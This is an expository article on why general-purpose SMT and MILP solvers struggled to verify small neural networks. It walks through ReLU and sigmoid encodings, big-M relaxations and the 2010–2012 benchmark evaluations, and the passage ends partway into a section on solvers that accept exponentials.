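# Why general-purpose SMT and MILP solvers failed on piecewise-linear encodings of neural networks

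## Networks, properties and the two kinds of solver

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, not only on the inputs tested. One way is to write the network as logical or arithmetic constraints and give them to a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values satisfying all of them. Between 2010 and 2017, several research groups tried this with solvers built for other jobs, such as checking software or planning production. The hard part was usually solving the constraints, not writing them. The solvers ran out of time on networks of tens to a few hundred neurons, far smaller than those in practical use. Later researchers got much better results from the same kind of solver, so it is still open to question how much of the failure was due to the solvers and how much to the constraints.

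### What a network computes

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation, z. It then applies a fixed activation function to z and passes the result on. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write a whole layer as one equation, Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ₋₁ holds the previous layer's values, Wᵢ the weights and Bᵢ the biases. Training sets the weights and biases before verification starts, so they are constants, and everything in the equation except the activation function is linear.

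Two kinds of activation function matter for this history, saturating and piecewise linear. The earliest verification work dealt with saturating activations, which flatten out at both ends. The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) has the same shape between −1 and 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), is piecewise linear, with two straight pieces. When z is positive, the ReLU is active and outputs z; when z is negative, it is inactive and outputs 0. A neuron's phase is the piece it is on.

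An activation pattern is a choice of phase for every neuron. Once the pattern is fixed, every max(0, z) becomes either z or 0, and the network becomes a single linear function. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ patterns, although many may correspond to no input.

One small example is a network with one input x, two hidden ReLUs with pre-activations x and −x, and the output y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Katz and colleagues use a network of this shape as their running example and point out that its output always equals its input. If x is positive, the first neuron is active, the second is inactive, and y = x. If x is negative, the phases swap and y = 0 − (−x) = x. The neurons can be both active or both inactive only at x = 0. A person can see all this quickly, but a solver has to derive it from the constraints.

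### The verification query

Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, as Albarghouthi observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), so proving an image classifier "correct" is not a realistic aim. Researchers instead prove narrower properties, most of which have the same form: for every input that meets a precondition, the network's output meets a postcondition. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues call this form invariance in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018).

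Some invariance properties are global and cover the network's whole input domain. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) studied a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's hand from its six joint angles. They wanted to guarantee that the prediction would stay within set limits for all possible angles. Other properties are local. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network correctly labels an image as a cat, and its score for "cat" must stay above its score for "dog" when the brightness of each pixel shifts by up to 0.1.

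A claim about every input is awkward for a solver, which looks for one set of values that works. The standard remedy is to turn the question round and search for a violation. A verification query joins these constraints with "and":

- the input region, for instance −1 ≤ x ≤ 1;
- the network's own equations, neuron by neuron;
- the negation of the property.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, it returns "satisfiable", and the input values are a counterexample to the property. If it proves that no such values exist, it returns "unsatisfiable", which is the desired result because it means the property holds throughout the region.

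Albarghouthi gives nearly the smallest possible example, in which the function is f(x) = x, the inputs are within 0.1 of 1, and the claim is that the output is at least 1. The query includes the negated claim, that the output is below 1. The input x = 0.99 satisfies the query, so the claim is false. For the two-neuron network, suppose the region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the property is y < 1.5. The query then includes y ≥ 1.5, and a solver should find it unsatisfiable because y equals x and x never exceeds 1.

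All this assumes that the constraints describe the network exactly. Linear constraints can do that for a ReLU, but for a sigmoid they can only enclose the curve, which admits some behaviour that the real network doesn't have. An "unsatisfiable" answer is still a proof, but a "satisfiable" answer may be a false alarm, so somebody has to run the supposed counterexample through the real network to check it. A complete verifier is a method that, given enough time, always ends with either a proof or a genuine counterexample.

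### How an SMT solver works

A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas whose basic statements come from a mathematical theory. For neural networks, the theory is usually linear real arithmetic, with statements such as x + 2y ≤ 3. The usual design is DPLL(T), named after the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland procedure for SAT, with T for the theory. In this design, a SAT solver and a theory solver work in a loop. The SAT solver handles the "or"s in the formula, and the theory solver handles the inequalities that remain once the SAT solver has made its choices.

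1. **Boolean abstraction.** The solver replaces each distinct inequality with a true/false variable. The inequalities x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10 might become p and q. The abstraction no longer contains the fact that p and q can't both be true.
2. **Decision.** The SAT solver guesses a value for one variable and works out which other values the formula then forces.
3. **Simplex check.** The theory solver takes the inequalities that correspond to these choices and tests whether any real numbers satisfy them together.
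4. **Theory lemma.** If no numbers do, the theory solver returns a set of inequalities that contradict one another, and the SAT solver adds a clause forbidding that combination.
5. **Backtracking.** The SAT solver undoes enough of its decisions to satisfy the new clause, then carries on from there.

The loop stops with "satisfiable" when the theory solver accepts a set of choices that makes the whole formula true, and with "unsatisfiable" when the SAT solver has no choices left. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Monniaux, 2018) explains that real solvers also test partial sets of choices and, when the arithmetic already settles an undecided inequality, pass that result to the SAT solver. This is called theory propagation. For example, if x ≥ 1 is in force, x ≥ 0 must be true, so the SAT solver doesn't need to guess it.

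The check in step 3 normally uses a version of simplex, a linear programming algorithm, that Dutertre and de Moura published in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (2006). Nearly every leading SMT solver relies on it for linear arithmetic, according to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*. The solver first rewrites the formula so that all the linear equations are in one fixed table and each inequality becomes a lower or upper bound on a single variable. It keeps a trial value for every variable, and these values always satisfy the equations but may break some bounds. The solver repeatedly picks a variable that is out of bounds and shifts another variable in the same equation to bring it back, which may push something else out. If every variable that could help is already at its own limit, the bounds involved are contradictory, and they become the explanation in the lemma.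 Backtracking is fast because the solver only has to restore some old bounds.

On the two-neuron query, the SAT solver might first guess that the first neuron is active and the second inactive. With the first neuron active, y = x − h, where h is the second neuron's output. Since x is at most 1 and h is never negative, y can't exceed 1, but the query requires 1.5. The explanation consists of the bounds on x, h and y and the first neuron's active phase, but not the second neuron's phase. The lemma therefore rules out every pattern in which the first neuron is active, and the SAT solver has to make it inactive. Then y = −h, which is at most 0, so this also contradicts the query. The answer is "unsatisfiable" after two checks, which together cover all four patterns.

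The saving came entirely from the first lemma being short. If it had mentioned both neurons' phases, it would have removed just one pattern. Dutertre and de Moura call minimal explanations critical, and they found that two solvers that produced them performed dramatically better than a predecessor that did not. In their tests of theory propagation on a standard set of real-arithmetic problems, deriving every implied fact took too much computation, and deriving none also worked poorly. A lightweight, incomplete form of propagation did best, so they recommended it, though a solver that uses it may miss many implied facts.

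### How a MILP solver works

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) comes from operations research. A mixed-integer linear program minimises or maximises a linear objective subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The format has no "or", so encodings express alternatives with variables that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU, such a variable can select between the two phases. One can pose the two-neuron query by maximising y over the input region and checking whether the maximum reaches 1.5.

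Before searching, the solver runs a presolve phase that deletes redundant constraints, fixes variables that have only one possible value and narrows the ranges of others. It then drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program, called the LP relaxation. The relaxation allows every solution that the original problem allows, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum of y. If this bound is below 1.5, the property holds and the solver can stop.

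Otherwise the solver picks a switch whose value is fractional in the relaxation and branches on it. This creates two subproblems, with the switch set to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and the solver relaxes and bounds each in turn. Repeating this procedure, called branch-and-bound, produces a growing tree of subproblems. The solver prunes a subproblem when its linear program has no solution or when its bound is no better than the best whole-number solution found so far. In verification it can also prune as soon as the bound rules out a violation. Most solvers also tighten the relaxation with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. Leofante and colleagues describe the combination, branch-and-cut, as a general approach to such problems.

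How much branching the solver needs depends on how much slack the relaxation leaves. Suppose the constraints for the two-neuron network crudely assume that values may be as large as 10. The relaxation can then set the first neuron's switch to 0.55, between inactive (0) and active (1), which lets y reach 5.5, although its true maximum is 1. Branching fixes the switch at either 1, where y is at most 1, or 0, where y is at most 0. The solver prunes both branches, completing the proof after three linear programs.

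Both kinds of solver split the problem into cases and use linear programming techniques on each. They differ mainly in what they gain from each case. An SMT solver turns a failed case into a lemma that may eliminate other cases, while a MILP solver computes a numerical bound that approximately accounts for all the undecided neurons at once.

### Why the tools looked promising

The case for trying SMT solvers on networks around 2010 rested partly on how much the solvers had improved. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) cited the field's annual competition, held since 2005, as evidence that the solvers' performance and capacity were "increasing steadily". That was a reasonable reading of the competition as a whole, but there was less steady improvement in linear real arithmetic, the part that networks needed. Barrett, Deters and colleagues, in *6 Years of SMT-COMP*, reran each year's winner on the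 same 202 problems with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The 2005 winner solved 166, the 2006 winner solved 183, and the winners from 2008 to 2010 solved 185 or 186. Nearly all the progress had come in one step, when the solver Yices adopted the simplex method of Dutertre and de Moura.

SMT solvers run simplex on exact fractions, whereas most numerical software uses rounded floating-point numbers. Monniaux (2009), in *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure*, noted that exact arithmetic works well in program analysis, where each inequality involves few variables and small coefficients, but is slow on denser problems with larger coefficients. Fully connected layers produce dense problems because each neuron's equation involves every neuron in the previous layer, and trained weights are rarely simple fractions.

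There was also a mathematical reason for optimism. With the activation pattern fixed, a query is a linear program, and Albarghouthi notes that without the "or"s the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The same is true of a sigmoid network once each curve has been replaced with a few linear pieces. The number of patterns grows exponentially, but SAT solvers had handled very large industrial formulas despite exponential worst cases. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance, but even they add that SAT and SMT solvers often perform reasonably in practice. Researchers hoped that lemmas and bounds would eliminate many patterns at once, as they do in the two-neuron network.

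Pulina and Tacchella made the first attempt in 2010, on a network of sigmoid neurons, and followed it in 2012 with a broad evaluation of the SMT solvers available then. In 2015 Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied iSAT3, an SMT solver that narrows intervals instead of running simplex, to a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. ReLU networks became the focus in 2017. Katz and colleagues published Reluplex that February and tested it on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and Ehlers published *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* in May.

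## Turning ReLUs into constraints

Activation functions are usually the only nonlinear part of a verification query. For a ReLU with pre-activation z and output h, the encoding must express h = max(0, z) in a form the solver accepts. Researchers have used several exact encodings, which differ in how much a solver can deduce before it has picked a phase for any neuron.

### As a logical formula

The most direct form spells out the two phases:

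(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)

Both halves apply when z = 0, but the overlap is harmless because both give h = 0. Some encodings still avoid it by using a strict inequality. For example, *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) uses z < 0 in the inactive half. Albarghouthi instead writes the ReLU as two if-then rules: if z > 0 then h = z, and if z ≤ 0 then h = 0.

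Albarghouthi calls an encoding sound if it includes all of the neuron's behaviour and complete if it includes nothing else. The ReLU formula is both, and so is the formula for a whole network, which joins the neurons' formulas with "and" and adds equations that connect each neuron's inputs to the previous layer's outputs. The solver's answer is therefore reliable whether it is "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

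In practice, people usually write such formulas in SMT-LIB, a common input language for SMT solvers. Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026), in *The SMT-LIB Standard*, define the language as part of an international project that also maintains a library of benchmark problems. SMT-LIB puts each operator before its arguments and has an if-then-else operator, `ite`. With it, a ReLU takes one line, which Katz and colleagues used for every SMT solver they tested:

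```
(assert (= h (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))
```

A ReLU's output h equals its input z if z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise. Simplex can't process an if-then-else, so the solver has to turn it back into cases, typically a pair of rules like Albarghouthi's. The theory solver gets one of the equations h = z and h = 0 only after the SAT solver has decided whether z ≥ 0.

### As inequalities with a switch

The MILP form replaces the "or" with a 0/1 variable b, where 1 means active and 0 means inactive. It also needs two numbers, l and u, such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use these constraints:

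```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·b
h ≤ z − l·(1 − b)
b ∈ {0, 1}
```

If b = 1, the third line becomes h ≤ u, which is redundant, and the fourth becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this forces h = z, and since h can't be negative, neither can z. If b = 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the second line then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which always holds because l is a valid lower bound. The two values of b therefore reproduce the two cases of the disjunction. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) extends the argument to whole networks and proves that, given valid bounds for every neuron, the SMT version has a solution exactly when the MILP version does.

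The encoding is correct only if the bounds are valid. The third and fourth lines are big-M constraints, which the 0/1 variable switches off by adding a large constant. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, warn that constants that are too large cause numerical problems, while constants that are too small make the model wrong. Suppose z can reach 2 but u is set to 1. An input that gives z = 1.5 then needs both h ≥ 1.5 and h ≤ 1, so the constraints exclude it. If every counterexample were excluded this way, the solver would report a false property as proved. A constant that is too large never causes this logical error, but it can make the search much slower.

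*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) uses one of several variants of this form, with a single constant M for both limits (l = −M and u = M). It lists six inequalities, but two of them follow from the other four. Big-M is still the most widely used formulation for ReLU networks, according to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026).

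### As indicator constraints

Many MILP solvers also accept if-then constraints directly, under the name indicator constraints. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, split z into a positive part h and a negative part s. With b = 1 meaning active, as above (they use the opposite convention), their encoding is:

```
z = h − s,   h ≥ 0,   s ≥ 0
b = 1  →  s ≤ 0
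b = 0  →  h ≤ 0
```

The first line alone doesn't determine h, because adding the same amount to h and s leaves z unchanged. If z = 1, for instance, h = 1 with s = 0 and h = 4 with s = 3 are both solutions. The two indicator constraints force either h or s to zero, which leaves only the correct pair.

With indicator constraints, the user doesn't have to choose M, but the solver may still need one. Fischetti and Jo explain that solvers either convert these constraints internally into big-M inequalities, if finite bounds are available, or handle them implicitly during the search. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, had to do the conversion themselves because the open-source solver SYMPHONY doesn't support indicator constraints. They set M to the variable's upper bound, which is the smallest valid choice. When no upper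 bound was available, they used 100, which is valid only if the variable never exceeds 100.

Fischetti and Jo also point out that finding a feasible solution is easy in these models, whereas it can be hard in most MILP problems with switches. Once the input is fixed, every h and s has exactly one possible value, the one the network would compute, and b is fixed too unless z = 0. Any allowed input therefore extends to a solution of the network's constraints. A random setting of the switches, however, may correspond to no input. The query becomes hard when the user adds the negated property and the solver has to show that no input satisfies it.

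### Counting the choices

None of these encodings is large. In the SMT form, each ReLU contributes two real variables (z and h), one equation for the weighted sum and one two-way choice. The MILP form has the same variables and equation, plus one 0/1 variable and four inequalities. The indicator form adds s and replaces the big-M inequalities with two indicator constraints. Albarghouthi notes that the logical encoding grows linearly with the size of the network, unlike the number of activation patterns.

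Bounds can remove some of the choices in advance. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive throughout the region and h = 0 replaces the whole encoding. If l ≥ 0, it is always active and h = z is enough. Tjeng and colleagues call these neurons stably inactive and stably active, and introduce a 0/1 variable only for the unstable ones, so the number of free 0/1 variables equals the number of unstable neurons (*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, 2026). An SMT encoding can be simplified in the same way, but only after computing bounds, which the plain if-then-else form doesn't include.

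Some other network components have more than two cases. A max-pooling unit, common in image networks, outputs the largest of several inputs, so it has one case per input. Tjeng and colleagues give each input its own 0/1 variable and require exactly one to equal 1. They also drop any input whose upper bound is no higher than another input's lower bound, since it can't affect the maximum. Cheng and colleagues instead build a four-input maximum from three two-input ones. The "hard tanh" function, which equals z between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range, needs a three-way disjunction.

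### A ten-block example

The two-neuron network in the previous section is too small to show how solvers get into difficulty. A better test is a network made of ten identical blocks. Each block has two inputs of its own, x1 and x2, both between −1 and 1, and computes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- g = h1 + h2

The network's output y is the sum of the ten values of g. The whole network has 20 inputs and 20 ReLUs, and the query is whether y can reach 35. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses the same pair of neurons as the first layer of its worked example.

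The answer can be found by hand. The pre-activations are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and each ranges over exactly [−2, 2]. The block's output depends on the phases:

| h1 | h2 | Output g | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

So a block never exceeds 2, and it reaches 2 whenever x1 = 1, regardless of x2. The blocks share no inputs, so all ten can reach 2 at once. The maximum of y is therefore 10 × 2 = 20, and the answer to the query is no by a wide margin.

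The threshold of 35 makes the query harder for a solver than it looks. Each ReLU can output as much as 2, so bounding each one separately gives a maximum of 4 per block and 40 in total. But h1 reaches 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1, where h2 is 0, so ruling out 35 requires accounting for how the two neurons depend on each other. The number of activation patterns also adds to the difficulty. The two diagonals of the input square divide it into four triangles, one for each row of the table, so every block can show all four patterns. The ten blocks together have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, patterns, and each one corresponds to some input.

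In SMT-LIB, with the variable declarations left out, one block is:

```
(assert (and (>= x1 (- 1)) (<= x1 1)))
(assert (and (>= x2 (- 1)) (<= x2 1)))
(assert (= z1 (+ x1 x2)))
(assert (= z2 (- x1 x2)))
(assert (= h1 (ite (>= z1 0) z1 0)))
(assert (= h2 (ite (>= z2 0) z2 0)))
(assert (= g (+ h1 h2)))
```

The full query repeats this ten times with fresh variable names, defines y as the sum of the ten outputs and asserts `(>= y 35)`.

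The MILP version of the block uses l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons:

```
−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,   −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
h1 ≥ 0,   h1 ≥ z1,   h1 ≤ 2·b1,   h1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 − b1)
h2 ≥ 0,   h2 ≥ z2,   h2 ≤ 2·b2,   h2 ≤ z2 + 2·(1 − b2)
g = h1 + h2
b1, b2 ∈ {0, 1}
```

One can either add y ≥ 35 as a constraint or maximise y and compare the maximum with 35. The full MILP has 20 binary variables, one for each if-then-else term in the SMT version.

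To check the block, take x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1, so that z1 = 1.5 and z2 = −0.5. Both the SMT and MILP versions give h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0, and the MILP version also gives b1 = 1 and b2 = 0. Setting b2 to 1 would require h2 ≤ −0.5, which contradicts h2 ≥ 0.

The bounds in this example are as tight as possible. Tjeng and colleagues note that simple interval arithmetic is optimal for a network's first layer because the inputs vary independently. However, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that the big-M constants grow exponentially with the number of layers.

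### Same solutions, different starting information

Before choosing any phases, a solver can use only the constraints that hold in every case. In the if-then-else form, none of these limits h, so simplex can assign any values to h1 and h2, and y can also take any value, until the SAT solver starts choosing phases.

Moving the lower bounds outside the disjunction improves this formula. *Verification of Neural Networks* does so in its SMT encoding of the maximum of two values, which for a ReLU amounts to h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z and (h ≤ 0 or h ≤ z). The solutions are the same as before, but the solver can now use both lower bounds from the start. Indicator constraints provide the same two bounds, since s = h − z can't be negative.

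The MILP form adds an upper limit on h. When the solver relaxes b to any value between 0 and 1, the block's constraints include h ≤ 2b and h ≤ z + 2 − 2b. Adding the two cancels b and leaves 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1. On a graph of h against z, this inequality, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z enclose a triangle with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). Gokavarapu proves that the relaxation always produces such a triangle for an unstable neuron, and that it is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph between l and u.

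The differences are easy to see at z = 0, where the true output is 0:

| Encoding | Limits on h before any choice | Values of h allowed at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| If-then-else | none | any number |
| Lower bounds outside the choice | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z | 0 or more |
| Indicator constraints, before the solver adds bounds | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z | 0 or more |
| MILP with l = −2, u = 2 | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z/2 + 1 | 0 to 1 |

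These differences come from the encodings, not the solvers. The inequality h ≤ z/2 + 1 is linear arithmetic, so anyone who has the bounds can add it to an SMT formula. A MILP with loose bounds loses most of its advantage. With limits of −1,000 and 1,000, the relaxation would allow h to reach 500 at z = 0.

An encoding can be tighter than the triangle. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) call a formulation sharp if its relaxation allows only points in the smallest convex region containing the exact solutions. The MILP form is sharp when z is a single variable, but not when z is a sum of several inputs. The first neuron of the block is one of their examples, scaled down to two inputs. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, z1 is 0 and the relaxation allows h1 = 1. The tightest convex relaxation would allow only the true value,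 0, because this input is a corner of the square and no mixture of other inputs can produce it. The triangle depends only on z1, so it allows the same values of h1 at this corner as at the centre of the square, where z1 is also 0.

An extra inequality can remove the error at that corner. Since x1 is at most 1, h1 ≤ 1 + x2 holds everywhere in the square, and at x2 = −1 it forces h1 to be 0. With n inputs instead of two, the error at such a corner grows to n/2, which can be large in wide layers. Anderson and colleagues derived a family of inequalities of this kind. Adding a few rounds of them sped up the commercial MILP solver Gurobi by orders of magnitude on image-classifier queries without changing the set of exact solutions.

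## Sigmoid networks cut into linear pieces: the benchmark challenge of 2010 to 2012

The exact encodings in the previous section work only for piecewise-linear functions. The first networks encoded for SMT solvers used logistic sigmoids, which linear constraints can only bound, not represent exactly. Whoever wrote the constraints had to choose how many linear pieces to divide the sigmoid into, which also determined how many cases the solver had to check.

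### Boxes around a curve

In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella enclosed the sigmoid in a row of rectangles. They cut the horizontal axis into intervals of equal width, w. The curve is steepest at z = 0, where its slope is 1/4, so it can't rise by more than w/4 across any interval. A rectangle that starts at the curve's height at the left end of an interval and extends upwards by w/4 therefore contains that stretch of the curve. On the far left, where the curve is below w/4, one long rectangle from height 0 to w/4 is enough. Another, from height 1 − w/4 to 1, covers the far right.

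With w = 0.5, each rectangle is 0.125 high and ten of them cover the entire curve. In a formula, each rectangle becomes one disjunct. Two of the ten are:

(0 ≤ z ≤ 0.5 and 0.5 ≤ h ≤ 0.625) or (0.5 ≤ z ≤ 1 and 0.622 ≤ h ≤ 0.748) or …

Every inequality here is linear, so an ordinary SMT solver can process the formula. But z no longer determines h, because the solver may choose any value of h inside a rectangle.

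Suppose the property to prove is that h stays below 0.6 when z is between 0 and 0.1. The property is true, because the sigmoid reaches only 0.525 at z = 0.1. But the first disjunct allows h = 0.6, so the solver reports a false counterexample. If w is 0.05 instead, the rectangles are only 0.0125 high, and none of them allows h to exceed 0.538 in this range. The solver can now prove the property, but it has ten disjuncts for every one it had before. Pulina and Tacchella's tool, NeVer, handled this trade-off by starting with wide pieces and narrowing them slightly after each false counterexample.

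### From pieces to combinations

If each of n neurons has p pieces, there are pⁿ ways to choose one piece for every neuron. With ten pieces each, 20 neurons have 10²⁰ combinations, compared with about a million for the 20 ReLUs of the ten-block network. A program that checked a billion combinations per second would take about a millisecond to check the million and roughly 3,000 years to check the 10²⁰.

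The formula has only 200 disjuncts for 20 such neurons, and each lemma may eliminate many combinations, so pⁿ is an upper limit on the work, not an estimate of the running time.

Pulina and Tacchella measured how finer pieces affected problem size and solving time on their robot-arm network, which had only three hidden neurons. They used HySAT, a predecessor of the interval-based solver iSAT3, to check whether the predicted coordinate of the arm's hand always stayed between −0.65 and 0.65 metres, and repeated the check at three piece widths. In the table below, the variables, clauses and times are their measurements, and the numbers of pieces and combinations follow from the definition of the rectangles.

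| Width of each piece | Pieces per neuron | Combinations for 3 neurons | Variables in HySAT | Clauses in HySAT | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | about 180 | about 6 million | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005 | about 2,700 | about 19 billion | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

Pulina and Tacchella multiplied the number of variables by the number of clauses as a rough measure of size, and concluded that ten times more precision makes the encoding at least 100 times larger. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) repeats that figure as evidence that the approach is hard to scale. But the variables and clauses each grew by only 9 to 15 times at each step. The real problem was running time, which grew more than 200-fold at the first step and more than 3,000-fold at the second, close to the growth in the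 number of combinations. HySAT was almost certainly still ruling out combinations in groups, since checking 19 billion individually in 27 hours would require about 200,000 checks per second. But at the second step the groups did not grow nearly fast enough to offset the extra combinations.

The extra precision was unnecessary, since all three runs proved the same property and the coarsest took only 0.13 seconds. Narrow pieces only help when the limit in the property is close to what the network can output. For limits of ±0.575 metres, NeVer needed eleven rounds and narrowed the pieces to about 0.19, with HySAT taking five seconds in total. At ±0.55, NeVer found a genuine counterexample, so no encoding could have proved that limit. The three-neuron network was therefore manageable as long as the pieces were not much narrower than the property required.

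### The evaluations of 2011 and 2012

The 2010 experiment used only three neurons and one solver, so it provided little evidence about SMT solvers in general. Pulina and Tacchella next turned their encodings into benchmarks and ran several solvers on them. In a first comparison, published in 2011, they found the encodings hard enough for the best solvers of the time to limit what anyone could verify in practice. The extended version, *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2012), presented network verification as a new application domain and an "outstanding challenge" for the solvers.

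The later evaluation went beyond output ranges. A guarantee that the output stays within fixed limits is not worth much by itself, because an engineer can get the same guarantee by clipping the output. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a blog post about the original method, makes this objection and notes that the follow-up paper considered a subtler property, local safety. Roughly, local safety requires that an input close to a known example produce an output close to that example's output, much like the local properties of image classifiers. According to a 2018 survey by Leofante and colleagues, including Pulina and Tacchella, the 2012 work also covered global sensitivity, or how strongly the output responds to input changes across the whole domain.

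Checking sensitivity can take much more computation than checking an output range. A direct encoding compares the outputs for two different inputs, so it needs two copies of the network. A 20-neuron network therefore puts 40 neurons in the formula, and with ten linear pieces per neuron, the number of combinations rises from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰.

The robot-arm task changed too. In the 2010 version, the network predicted a position that anyone could calculate exactly from the joint angles using geometry, so a network wasn't really needed. In the newer version, the network took joint positions and velocities and predicted the internal forces and torques, including the effects of gravity and inertia, which are much harder to calculate by hand.

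The networks were still small. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* reports that the largest had 20 hidden neurons and that Yices looked like the best solver, although scaling remained a problem. Katz and colleagues also give the figure of 20, but describe it as the most that the technique could handle. This is a slightly different claim, since some solvers might have handled a larger network than any in the benchmarks. The difficulty of a query also depends on the property and the width of the pieces, not just the number of neurons. Leofante and colleagues give only a rough number of activation functions, "in the order of tens", and say that the encoding hardly scales to the deep networks in use by 2018.

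*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) draws a broader conclusion, citing Pulina and Tacchella and one other work as a sign that SMT solvers could not verify entire non-linear networks of realistic size. That is a fair description of what people could verify at the time, but it goes too far as a judgment of the solvers, because they were given one computationally demanding approximation of the sigmoid networks rather than the networks themselves.

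### How many pieces does a sigmoid need?

A close fit takes many rectangles because their tops and bottoms are flat, while the curve slopes. Linear arithmetic can also express sloped lines, so on each interval one can instead draw the straight line joining the two ends of the curve and a parallel line that just touches the curve on its bulging side. The curve lies between these two lines, and the strip they form is much thinner than a rectangle of the same width.

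The saving grows as the pieces get narrower. A rectangle's height is proportional to the width of the interval, but a strip's height is proportional to the square of the width. For the sigmoid it is at most about 0.012·w², provided one of the cuts is at z = 0, where the curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. Strips of width 1 are therefore at most about 0.012 high. Rectangles need a width of 0.05 to be that accurate. Ten strips between −5 and 5, plus a flat piece at each end, do the work of about 180 rectangles:

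| Enclosure, accurate to 0.0125 | Pieces per neuron | Combinations for 3 neurons | Combinations for 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rectangles | about 180 | about 6 million | about 10⁴⁵ |
| Sloping strips | 12 | 1,728 | about 4 × 10²¹ |

So a different piecewise-linear approximation of the same curve, with the same accuracy, removes more than 99.9% of the combinations for the three-neuron network. A timeout on these benchmarks therefore can't be blamed on the solver alone, though the solvers might still have failed on 20 neurons, which would leave 4 × 10²¹ combinations. The encoder has no such freedom with a ReLU network, because every unstable neuron has exactly two phases. If the activation function can be chosen freely, another way to avoid the problem is to build the network from "hard tanh" units, which have three linear pieces and need no approximation. Twenty of them give 3²⁰,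 or about 3.5 billion, combinations.

The same choice arises with a MILP solver. *Verisig* (2018) compares its own method for sigmoid networks with a MILP encoding. The encoding bounds each sigmoid above and below with piecewise-linear functions and gives every piece its own 0/1 variable, exactly one of which must equal 1. It needed roughly 100 pieces per neuron to match the accuracy of the new method. The smallest networks in the test had two layers of 16 neurons, so encoding them took about 3,200 binary variables.

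Despite that number, the MILP solver Gurobi beat the new method on small networks and on wide networks with few layers. But as the number of layers rose towards ten, Gurobi's running time grew exponentially, while the new method's grew linearly. *Verisig* attributes this exponential growth to the increasing number of binary variables. That can't be the full explanation, because a wide, shallow network can have as many binary variables as a narrow, deep one. Depth also weakened the relaxation, because the encoding's big-M constants came from interval analysis, whose bounds tend to loosen with each layer. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the added variables. Gurobi's running time was also erratic. In one series, it solved a nine-layer network much faster than an eight-layer one.

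### Solvers that accept the exponential

Some newer SMT solvers accept exponentials, so the user can enter the sigmoid directly and leave any approximation to the solver. Because the user no longer chooses the linear pieces, this tests the solvers more directly. In 2023, researchers ran such a test on four solvers with default settings and a limit of one hour per query.

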